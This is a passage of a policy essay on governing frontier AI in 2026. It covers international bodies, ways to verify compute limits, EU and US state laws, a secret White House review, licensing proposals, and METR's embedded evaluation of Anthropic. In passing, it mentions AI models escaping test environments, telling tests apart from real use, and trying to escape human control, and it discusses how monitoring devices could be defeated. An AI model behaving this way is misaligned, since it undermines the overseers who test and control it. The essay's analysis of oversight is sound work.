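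China has gone furthest in founding an international body. Its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The signatories include Russia, Belarus, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). The organisation's stated purpose is to promote cooperation and ensure that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair", according to China's state news agency (Xinhua, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*).

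President Xi Jinping presented the organisation as an answer to the call of the Global South (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). He also promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training over five years (China Economic Review, *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations*, 2026). This appeals to many governments. In consultations before the UN's July dialogue on AI, governments were the only group to put building their own capacity first, while most other participants put safety first. China supports international governance of AI, but the aims that Xinhua lists do not include inspection or limits on model training. Its organisation would therefore be a weaker overseer than even the register that the October scientists want.

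The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing in Shanghai. In November he asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to broker a global agreement during the UK's upcoming G20 presidency. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) supports the attempt but warns that it needs both the United States and China.

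Joining one international initiative on AI has not stopped countries from supporting others. Kazakhstan helped found China's organisation and has also joined Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on the supply of chips and AI. Germany and the Netherlands joined Pax Silica in June and signed the call for stronger oversight in September.

### What countries could verify

A country gains little from a limit on AI if it can't tell whether its rivals are keeping to it. Baker and colleagues, who reviewed the research and interviewed 18 experts, say inspectors must confirm both that a country has truthfully described the work done in its known data centres and that it has no hidden ones. They describe six methods, each of which could in principle be enough for both checks if fully developed.

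| Method | What it could show | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | What each chip has been used for | Some versions are common, but a determined state could probably get round them |
| Taps on the links between chips | Whether the traffic matches the declared work | Some versions could be fitted to existing chips; the strongest need new hardware |
| Sensors such as power meters | Whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | Could be fitted to existing chips, but technical problems remain |
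| Whistleblower programmes | False declarations and hidden projects | Ready to use; success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions in a country's account | Simple and well tried, but people may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and false declarations | In use already, but other countries can't easily check the findings |

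These methods suit rules about large projects, which Baker and colleagues define as those using thousands of AI chips for several months. An inspectorate might be able to confirm that a company had stayed within a computing limit when training a model, or had run a required test before releasing it widely. But it might miss a large number of chips scattered across many small sites.

Cheaper training will make this harder. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $1 million in four years, and a project that small could escape rules written for large ones. Chip monitoring would also contribute little to an incident register, because a model can break out of its test environment without using much computing power.

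Even if a perfect inspection confirmed that a model scored below the agreed limit on a test for help with biological weapons, it would leave open the scientific question of whether the test measures the danger well.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) accept in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that many of the ideal verification tools are not yet feasible, but argue that wider access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often replace them. That makes verification possible sooner, but only for governments willing to let foreign inspectors into some of their most sensitive buildings.

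### Consent, speed and secrecy

The great powers have shown little sign of that willingness. On the day the joint statement appeared, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (The Canadian Press, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026).

Supporters of an international body reply that a crisis can change minds quickly. Baker and colleagues point to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, after which the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear weapons despite their rivalry. Less than a year later, they and the United Kingdom banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. They left out underground tests, largely because they could not agree on inspections. A frightening AI incident might likewise persuade governments to sign an agreement, but they would probably restrict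 only what they could already check.

Trager and colleagues also suggest getting around a refusal by starting with a small group of countries and adding others later. That group could run a register and agree on standards straight away, but it would have far more trouble limiting frontier development without the two countries where most of it happens.

Negotiation is also slow. The September 2025 appeal for "red lines" gave governments until the end of 2026 to agree on them, and Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* predicted that turning its words into action would be difficult. Five weeks before the deadline, Guterres was asking for another year. Tanner and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of the software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, agents could handle tasks three to eight times as long after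 a year of talks.

Weak bodies can start faster. China's organisation went from proposal to signature in a year, and a board of regulators would need no treaty. Trager and colleagues thought that countries could agree on the structure of their proposed certification body within six months of a summit and leave the standards for later. Three years later, the September signatories were still asking UN members to explore the idea.

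The third objection is that inspectors could leak or steal what they see. A model's weights fit on portable drives, and anyone who copied them would have the finished product. Trager and colleagues warn that states might try to use a monitoring organisation to get hold of frontier technology. Under their design, a country with frontier companies could leave the monitoring to its own regulator, so foreign officials would not need to see the companies' secrets. Other countries would then have to trust that regulator, which may be hardest when a government is itself behind a secret project.

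Baker and colleagues hope to avoid this trade-off with devices that analyse sensitive data on site and report only whether a country has complied. Both sides would have to check that the devices contained no backdoors. Engineers have yet to build or properly test many of them, so for now a more thorough inspection carries a greater risk of leaks.

### National regulators first

Many who want an international body would begin with national ones. The Venice scientists proposed that countries first create authorities to deal with AI incidents and risks within their borders, then have them cooperate, and only later set up a global body. In June, OpenAI similarly proposed in *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) that the United States strengthen CAISI, the government's testing institute, as the main federal body for frontier safety.

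This order is practical because international organisations usually act through national law, and the certification design needs national regulators to certify. A national agency can also demand documents and fine a company without waiting for a foreign government to agree.

But waiting until every country has finished would be a mistake. Regulators that develop separately may define incidents differently or require incompatible tests, and companies and officials will resist changing the rules once they have built systems around them. Agreeing on a common form for incident reports would take little effort, and willing countries could do it while their legislatures are still debating stronger powers.

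A national regulator is less suited to limiting training, because it does not remove a country's fear of falling behind. The United States could create a strong agency and still refuse to slow its companies until it could check what China was doing. Baker and colleagues therefore want governments and companies to fund trials of the monitoring devices, and to have specialists try to defeat them, before anyone needs them for a treaty.

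## The case for a government regulator that can approve or stop AI systems

Unlike a private tester or an international register, a national regulator can act against a company that refuses to cooperate. The European Union already has an agency that can withdraw a frontier model from its market. The United States has blocked and delayed models without a specific law for doing so, and most American proposals would replace that practice with a defined procedure.

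### What only a state can do

Outside evaluators learned a good deal about the frontier companies in 2026, but the companies set the terms. No American agency had a standing right to read the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment. A regulator with the power to demand access would have had that right, and could have gone to court if Anthropic had refused.

A voluntary promise binds only the companies that make it. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei's warning that one defecting company is enough to endanger the public, even if Anthropic and most of its rivals operate safely. A law that held back all equally capable models would also ease the competitive pressure that the companies' employees described in July, at least between American firms.

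Voters can replace a government, but they have no say over METR's directors or Anthropic's board. In November, voters gave the Democrats control of both houses of Congress, and Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, told Newsweek that voters had shown they were unhappy about AI. Elections control a regulator only loosely, since few people vote on how an agency tests models. Courts control it more tightly when it has to publish its rules and explain its decisions.

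### What the law allows now

The EU's AI Act comes closest to giving an overseer all six powers. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models cover those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). Since 2 August 2025, companies that offer such models in the EU have had to test them, reduce the risks, secure the weights and report serious incidents. For models already on the market by then, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

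The European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties a year later, on 2 August 2026. The amendments that postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, did not change that date. The Office can now demand documents and conduct its own evaluation of a model, using the source code if necessary. It can require a company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also impose fines, which the company can challenge in the EU's Court of Justice.

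The AI Office has no power to approve models. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the computing threshold, but can release the model without waiting for an answer. The Act also applies mainly to models on the European market, so a model that a company uses only in its own California offices probably falls outside it.

Even the reporting duty has gaps. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the duty depends on a single definition whose scope is unclear. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. It has not said whether it told the AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. The AI Office can demand documents about an incident only after it learns that the incident happened.

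California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, and places most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a safety framework. They must also, normally every three months, send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries inform California about systems that the European rules may miss.

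New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's original version would have forbidden a company to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a text that dropped this prohibition and was much closer to California's.

| Power | EU AI Office | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Documents, risk assessments and serious incidents | Safety frameworks, internal-use risks, and incidents within 15 days | Safety frameworks, and incidents within 72 hours |
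| Access | Can evaluate models, including their source code | None | None |
| Standard-setting | Oversees a code of practice that companies may follow to show compliance | None; companies write their own frameworks | A new office in the state's financial regulator can write regulations |
| Approval | None | None | None |
| Stop | Can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None | None |
| Sanction | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

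SB 53 lets a company release a model no matter how dangerous tests show it to be, as long as the company reports truthfully and follows the framework it wrote. The largest fine for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to all of the law's duties, and a far smaller share of Google's. The state laws are therefore useful mainly as a source of information.

The American and British testing institutes have considerable technical skill but no power to compel anyone. The American institute, CAISI, tests models under agreements with the companies, and the British one also relies on companies to grant it access. The UK set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, said that it was not a regulator, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. Government testers can draw on classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that private evaluators mostly cannot see, but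 a company could end their work on its models by withdrawing its cooperation.

### Washington's unpublished framework

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review of advanced models before release. The order expressly disclaims any authority to require licences or permits, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (*New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*). In September, when the White House presented a separate accord with six companies, the vice-president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

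The review begins with a classified test of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. If the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides that the model has crossed a secret threshold, the government asks the developer for up to 30 days of access. After that, the developer can give the model to "trusted partners", such as firms that run critical infrastructure, and later to everyone else. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that a May draft allowed the government up to 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14.

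The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. The order also gives no criteria for choosing the trusted partners, a choice with commercial value because the chosen firms can use a powerful model before their competitors.

The administration finished the detailed framework by 1 August and showed it to selected companies. More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports their argument that secrecy entrenches the biggest companies while everyone else has to work without knowing what the framework says.

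Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the text under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The government still declined to release the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On 30 October it withheld all 30 records it had found (60 pages), including a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" (Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026)).

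Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. The description fits because companies can guess what might happen if they refuse to take part, even though participation is voluntary on paper. The administration barred foreigners from two Anthropic models in June and later delayed an OpenAI release. Companies cannot look up the rules the government will apply or find out how to appeal. Supporters of a regulator see this as an argument for legislation, because the United States already exercises approval power without the safeguards a statute could provide.

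### From medicines and reactors to models

Under a licensing system like the one for medicines, an AI company would have to persuade the regulator to approve a model before releasing it. Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate committee in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to revoke the licences.

The older licensing systems are slow. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took nearly four years to license two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a drug usually takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process. He also points out that AI models could hardly program four years ago and now produce most of the leading AI companies' code. A regulator as slow as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission would still be examining a model long after it became obsolete.

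In June, Amodei wrote that he preferred aviation as a precedent. Frontier models would undergo technical testing, and the government could block or reverse the release of any model that failed to meet high safety standards. He thought the most powerful systems might later need stricter rules, comparable to those for nuclear material.

His position on when the government should intervene has shifted since then. In October Politico obtained a draft bill from Anthropic that would have let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries (TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026)). The figures match the definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53, but there they help determine what a company must assess and report. Safety advocates said the draft's condition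 would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise the bill (Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026)).

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, goes further than his June proposal. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models, and evaluators would work inside the companies with access much like an employee's. The government could block training and internal use as well as release.

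Amodei also wants to limit how quickly AI systems can improve AI. A company that trained a much more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. The wait would give people time to find faults before the model could pass them on. A further rule would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry. He still opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

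Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait as an experiment, and has delayed training its next model from November to January. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that there might be six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's model, between the start of runaway self-improvement and extremely powerful AI. Waits of 14 days would then add 84 days in total, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. Neither wait would help much unless an inspector could confirm that the company was leaving the new model out of its research.

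### Congress and the economists

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. Congress has nevertheless considered similar powers, including in the three bills that would create a regulator able to block dangerous models and in the SAFE AI Act's draft limits on the speed of improvement. In September 2025, the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal also introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Companies would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing an advanced model, or pay at least $1 million a day. The bill makes release conditional only on taking part, so a company could apparently release a model that had done badly in the tests.

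Bills that have not passed by January, when the new Congress meets, will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Stanton reports that Senate Democrats intend to make AI a top priority. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects President Trump to veto whatever they pass, and overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in both houses. Parthasarathy thinks some Republicans may cooperate because they have seen the consequences of inaction.

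A federal law might also override state laws. Anthropic (2026) says in its Advanced AI Framework, published in June, that Congress should do this only if the federal rules are at least as strong as the framework's toughest measures, and only for state laws on the same subjects.

Support for government action extends well beyond people who work on AI safety. On 13 July 2026, four economists, Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham, published a letter with more than 200 other signatories. More than half were economists, and over a dozen had won Nobel Prizes. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, the investor Vinod Khosla and nearly two dozen Anthropic and OpenAI employees also signed. They wrote that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, and asked policymakers to build the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions"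 to steer it (Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent economists, tech executives call for new regulatory approach to AI*). The letter is good evidence that prominent economists want governments to act, but its wording could cover new taxes or retraining schemes as easily as a licensing agency, so it is weak evidence that they want governments to approve models.

### How approval would work

A law first has to define what triggers a review. Anthropic's framework would cover companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. A company can tell in advance whether it meets these conditions, but they would miss a small firm that found a cheap way to train a dangerous model, so Anthropic suggests adding a capability threshold later. The law must also specify when the review happens, because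 a review at release would come too late to address any risk from internal use.

The company then submits its evidence. Under the June framework, it would test each model for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. It would publish the results for each major new model and an overall risk report every six months. An independent evaluator would read the unredacted reports, examine the most capable models, question the company and publish its own opinion.

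The hardest choice is what to do when that evidence is inconclusive, as it often will be while models can distinguish a test from real use. Under a medicines-style licence, the model stays off the market because the company has not proved its case. Anthropic's framework would let the release go ahead. Its agency could act only if the company's assessment or the independent evaluation had found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, if the company had skipped a required report, or if the evaluator had lacked independence, skill, time or access. The agency could not act on its own judgement of the risk, even if the evaluator had missed something.

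The framework doesn't set a deadline for the agency's decision. American drug law offers two models. A company can begin human trials 30 days after filing its plan unless the FDA objects, so a slow regulator can't hold it up. But the company can't sell the finished drug until the FDA approves it, which protects the public from a hasty decision. For AI, a sensible compromise would be a short review, with one extension if the agency gives written reasons, and no release until the review ends.

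Waiting for approval matters most when a company intends to publish a model's weights, because no later order can recall the copies. The White House framework, however, exempts lower-cost open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026).

Finally, the company needs a way to appeal. Anthropic suggests that legislators either let the agency impose a penalty or ban, which the company could challenge in a fast-track court review, or require the agency to sue first. The second option gives companies more protection, but the model stays in use during the case. For an imminent catastrophe, Anthropic would therefore allow a temporary order that lapses after a set period unless a court upholds it.

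### Do governments have the staff?

Approval power is of little use to an agency that cannot judge the evidence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission employs nearly 3,000 people to supervise fewer than 100 power reactors and other nuclear facilities. The EU's AI Office had about 125 staff in 2025 for the whole AI Act, and it competes for recruits with companies that pay far more.

Money alone would not solve the problem quickly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined OpenAI's June proposal for federal oversight and found that it covered the override of state laws in much more detail than measurement methods, risk thresholds or the bodies that would assess models. Most of what the proposed system needed did not yet exist. Anthropic likewise concedes that its plan has no mature group of independent evaluators to rely on.

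One reply is that a government can use outside experts. The Federation of American Scientists wants the Department of Defense to bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, to check the classified tests. Those centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and government contracts, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. Anthropic proposes licensing private evaluators, paying them from a common fund and assigning some of them to companies at random, so that a company could not choose the most lenient one.

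The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, argues that the US government needs almost no preparation to require American companies to slow down. That is plausible for a crude order, such as a halt to all training above a certain size, but deciding whether a particular model is safe enough takes far more skill. The staffing objection therefore counts against giving a new agency full approval power on its first day. It counts much less against reporting and access powers, which would also help officials learn the work.

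Hiring experts does not guarantee that anyone will listen to them. CAISI, for example, reportedly played only a marginal part in the June decision on Anthropic's models. A statute could require the deciding official to publish the testers' findings and explain any departure from them.

### Could a government misuse the power?

The more serious objection is that a government could use an approval power to punish a critic or reward a friend. In China, a release requirement serves political ends. Since 2023, companies there have had to register many public chatbots with the Cyberspace Administration before launch, and much of the testing checks the answers for forbidden political content.

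In the United States, the main evidence is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers whose products might expose military systems to sabotage or spying.

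In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on 25 September an appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation that the Pentagon had made under a different law. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

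The appeals ruling should worry anyone designing a regulator, because every developer can influence its own models and the government could apply the same reasoning to any of them. A regulator with approval power could also keep a model from everyone, whereas this dispute concerned a customer's choice of supplier and left Anthropic free to sell to others.

Supporters can reply that a good statute would be much narrower than the powers the Pentagon used. Anthropic's framework would bar the agency from favouring or penalising a developer for reasons unrelated to its models' capabilities or test results, and would hold equally capable models to the same standard. In November, Amodei asked for a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions. If the agency published its criteria and gave written reasons, a judge could compare how it treated two companies and see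 whether a political quarrel explained any difference.

Such safeguards would be weakest where the government invoked national security, because judges tend to defer to the government in those cases and much of the evidence is secret. They would also help less if the president could dismiss the official who applied them. Putting the regulator outside the defence and intelligence agencies and giving its head a fixed term could reduce both problems but not eliminate them.

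The government would keep these powers even without a regulator, however. The administration blocked Anthropic's models and set up its secret review without new legislation. A company treated this way has fewer grounds for appeal than it would under a statute that listed the permitted reasons for blocking a model. The risk of abuse is a strong reason to reject a broad licensing law that lets officials decide case by case, but a weaker reason to reject a narrow one, provided Congress also stops the executive from using its older powers to get around the new limits.

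## The case for independent evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside organisation that works inside an AI company, with access like that of the company's senior staff. It can check what the company does but cannot stop it. It needs only the company's agreement to start work, whereas a new regulator would need a law, a budget and years of hiring. A few evaluators already work inside the frontier companies.

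### What specialists can do now

METR's pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI covered the period from 16 February to 16 March 2026. The companies let METR read their internal models' raw chains of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers, although no American law required them to.

Government agencies rely on the same small group of specialists. METR, a private evaluator, works with the UK's AI Security Institute and provides technical assistance to the European AI Office, the agency with the strongest legal powers over frontier models.

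That knowledge helps most when a company's evidence looks better than it is. In its February risk report, Anthropic argued there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about the model, but METR thought the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR still agreed the risk was very low, because later evidence, including its own tests, pointed the same way. An official could have learned to read such a survey critically, but METR had already studied how badly people answer similar ones.

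Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, doubts that the field is ready for ordinary auditing. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies' safety claims are too general for anyone to verify or disprove, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. Cotra wants outside teams to work like scientists, forming hypotheses about a danger and then looking for evidence, which suits specialists better than inspectors with a checklist.

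A permanent team inside the company can also repeat tests without negotiating a new visit. Repeat tests are useful because, as *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, an essay from the AI policy group Fathom, points out, an AI system can respond differently to the same input, and a system that passed a test may behave differently after an update.

### The letter of 18 September

In September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, along with Elon Musk, endorsed letting outside organisations evaluate AI from inside the companies. The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of groups that test AI systems, then published the conditions it thought necessary in a letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. The forum was founded and is chaired by Transluce, a nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI systems. More than 100 experts signed the letter, and there are now over 200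 signatories, according to Transluce's *Governance* page.

The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton also signed, though he is much less worried than Hinton about AI escaping human control. Many of the others run evaluation organisations and would gain work if companies accepted the letter's proposals.

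They want every frontier company to embed evaluators who would examine its models, any significant real-world harm, and how it trains, deploys and safeguards its systems. The AI Evaluator Forum set five conditions.

| Condition | What the signatories ask for | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | No ownership or control by a frontier company, no other significant business with it, no reward that depends on the findings, and full editorial control | A company buying or rewriting a verdict |
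| Several evaluators | Different organisations for different risks, free to say where they disagree with each other or with staff | One evaluator's blind spots, or reliance on a single friendly one |
| Transparency | Publication of methods, findings and terms of access, narrow secrecy agreements, and direct contact with the company's board | Verdicts that outsiders can't check, and managers who keep bad news from the board |
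| Protection from retaliation | Safeguards against lawsuits, and funding that continues after unwelcome findings | Evaluators softening a report to protect themselves |
| Access | The same systems, data, tools and rooms as senior staff doing similar work, and private conversations with employees | A company showing only what it has selected |

The first condition may already rule out Accenture, a consulting firm Anthropic has chosen as an evaluator. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names Accenture, METR and the biosecurity group SecureBio as evaluators. It also says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. But in December 2025 Accenture and Anthropic announced a partnership to bring Claude to Accenture's business clients. Accenture may not depend on income from the partnership, but it would be hard to call the partnership insignificant.

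The transparency condition lets a company temporarily redact a report to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. "Intellectual property" could cover a great deal at a company whose main asset is its research methods. The time limit is a more useful safeguard than the list of permitted reasons, because outsiders could eventually check the evidence even if a company had interpreted those reasons too broadly.

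The signatories mention lawsuits and lost funding as forms of retaliation. A company can punish an evaluator more easily by not inviting it back, and no funding arrangement can prevent that.

The signatories write that embedded evaluations "cannot address all oversight needs" and should complement wider efforts, including more public transparency and access for independent researchers. They also want their conditions "standardized, codified, and enforced", but do not say who should enforce them.

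### The AEF-1 standard

The forum had already published more detailed terms on 4 December 2025 in AEF-1, a standard and checklist for outside evaluations. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for evaluators' independence, their access and what they can publish. The September letter cites METR's four-company assessment, SecureBio's principles and a Transluce evaluation on mental health as early uses of the standard.

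A common standard lets readers compare evaluations that otherwise look alike. In September, for instance, METR published an assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 produced under much weaker terms than those of its four-company report. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and could query the model for ten business days. METR drafted the summary, but Anthropic could review and edit the text before both approved it. METR (2026) disclosed all this at the top of the page. A reader who knew only that METR had evaluated the model would have assumed METR was more independent than it was.

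In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who studies collective behaviour, argues that AEF-1 makes captured evaluators look independent. Bak-Coleman objects that its employment check misses recent jobs at the company being evaluated, past consulting and pending job offers, that it is lenient about family ties, and that it lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In a deliberately absurd example, a man gives his sister his shares in their AI company, leaves to found an evaluation group with their father's money, and then evaluates her company while it offers him a job.

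The forum could close most of these gaps by requiring more disclosure and a waiting period. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 imposes such a period on accounting firms, which cannot audit a public company if its chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit for the firm during the previous year.

A complete ban on former employees would do more harm in AI, because so few people have the relevant experience. David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto, who signed the September letter, told Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs*, that companies should not be "grading their own homework". Duvenaud used to lead an evaluations team at Anthropic, which gave him knowledge that an evaluator needs and the kind of tie that Bak-Coleman wants evaluators to disclose.

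Bak-Coleman's remaining criticism is harder to answer. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to go easy on the company, and AEF-1 cannot remove that incentive because only the company controls future access.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's assessment of research at Anthropic is the most detailed test so far of what an outside team can learn. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff investigated whether AI was speeding up the company's development of new AI. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens (credit for using its models), which METR used mostly for data analysis.

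METR saw scores for models that Anthropic had not released, and learned when most employees had gained access to each one and could start using it to help build its successor. But according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked to try the unreleased models nor was given the chance. Anthropic announced "employee-like" access for a METR team only two weeks before the work ended.

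Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. One of their main measures was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores on one scale. METR compared how quickly the scores had risen before and after October 2025:

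- In the main analysis, they rose 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
- Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.
- When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Either the index had understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a short account. In its summary of the result, AP (2026) said Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but left out the range and the restriction to well-specified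 tasks.

The access also revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI had less than doubled the speed of its research. The private version gave a central estimate just below two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but accepted that the true figure might exceed two. Brinsa reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was not false, but outsiders could not have known how close the estimate was to two.

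### What readers could not check

Anthropic redacted most of METR's strongest evidence from the assessment, but METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

A reader can therefore follow the benchmark calculation but not the most important steps after it. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the missing material includes METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. That analysis supports METR's view that the acceleration could continue, and whether it continues matters more for safety than the size of the past speed-up. Outsiders also cannot see some of the evidence behind the 80% estimate. The redacted evidence often had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

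Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy on scaling, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. The second reason deserves some weight, since publishing ways to speed up AI research would increase the danger METR was studying. But it only justifies keeping the evidence from rivals and the public, not from a second evaluator or a government official with a duty of secrecy, who could tell readers whether they agreed with METR.

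Mowshowitz would accept the redactions if that were the only way to get the report, but suggests that Congress subpoena the full version. Congress could do that without creating an agency, although a subpoena would give it one report rather than regular access.

Cotra's case for publishing evidence also applies to evaluators. If they have to show their evidence and methods, other scientists can tell which of them are competent, and companies find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones. Heavy redaction weakens the check on both the evaluators and the company.

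### Licensing private verifiers

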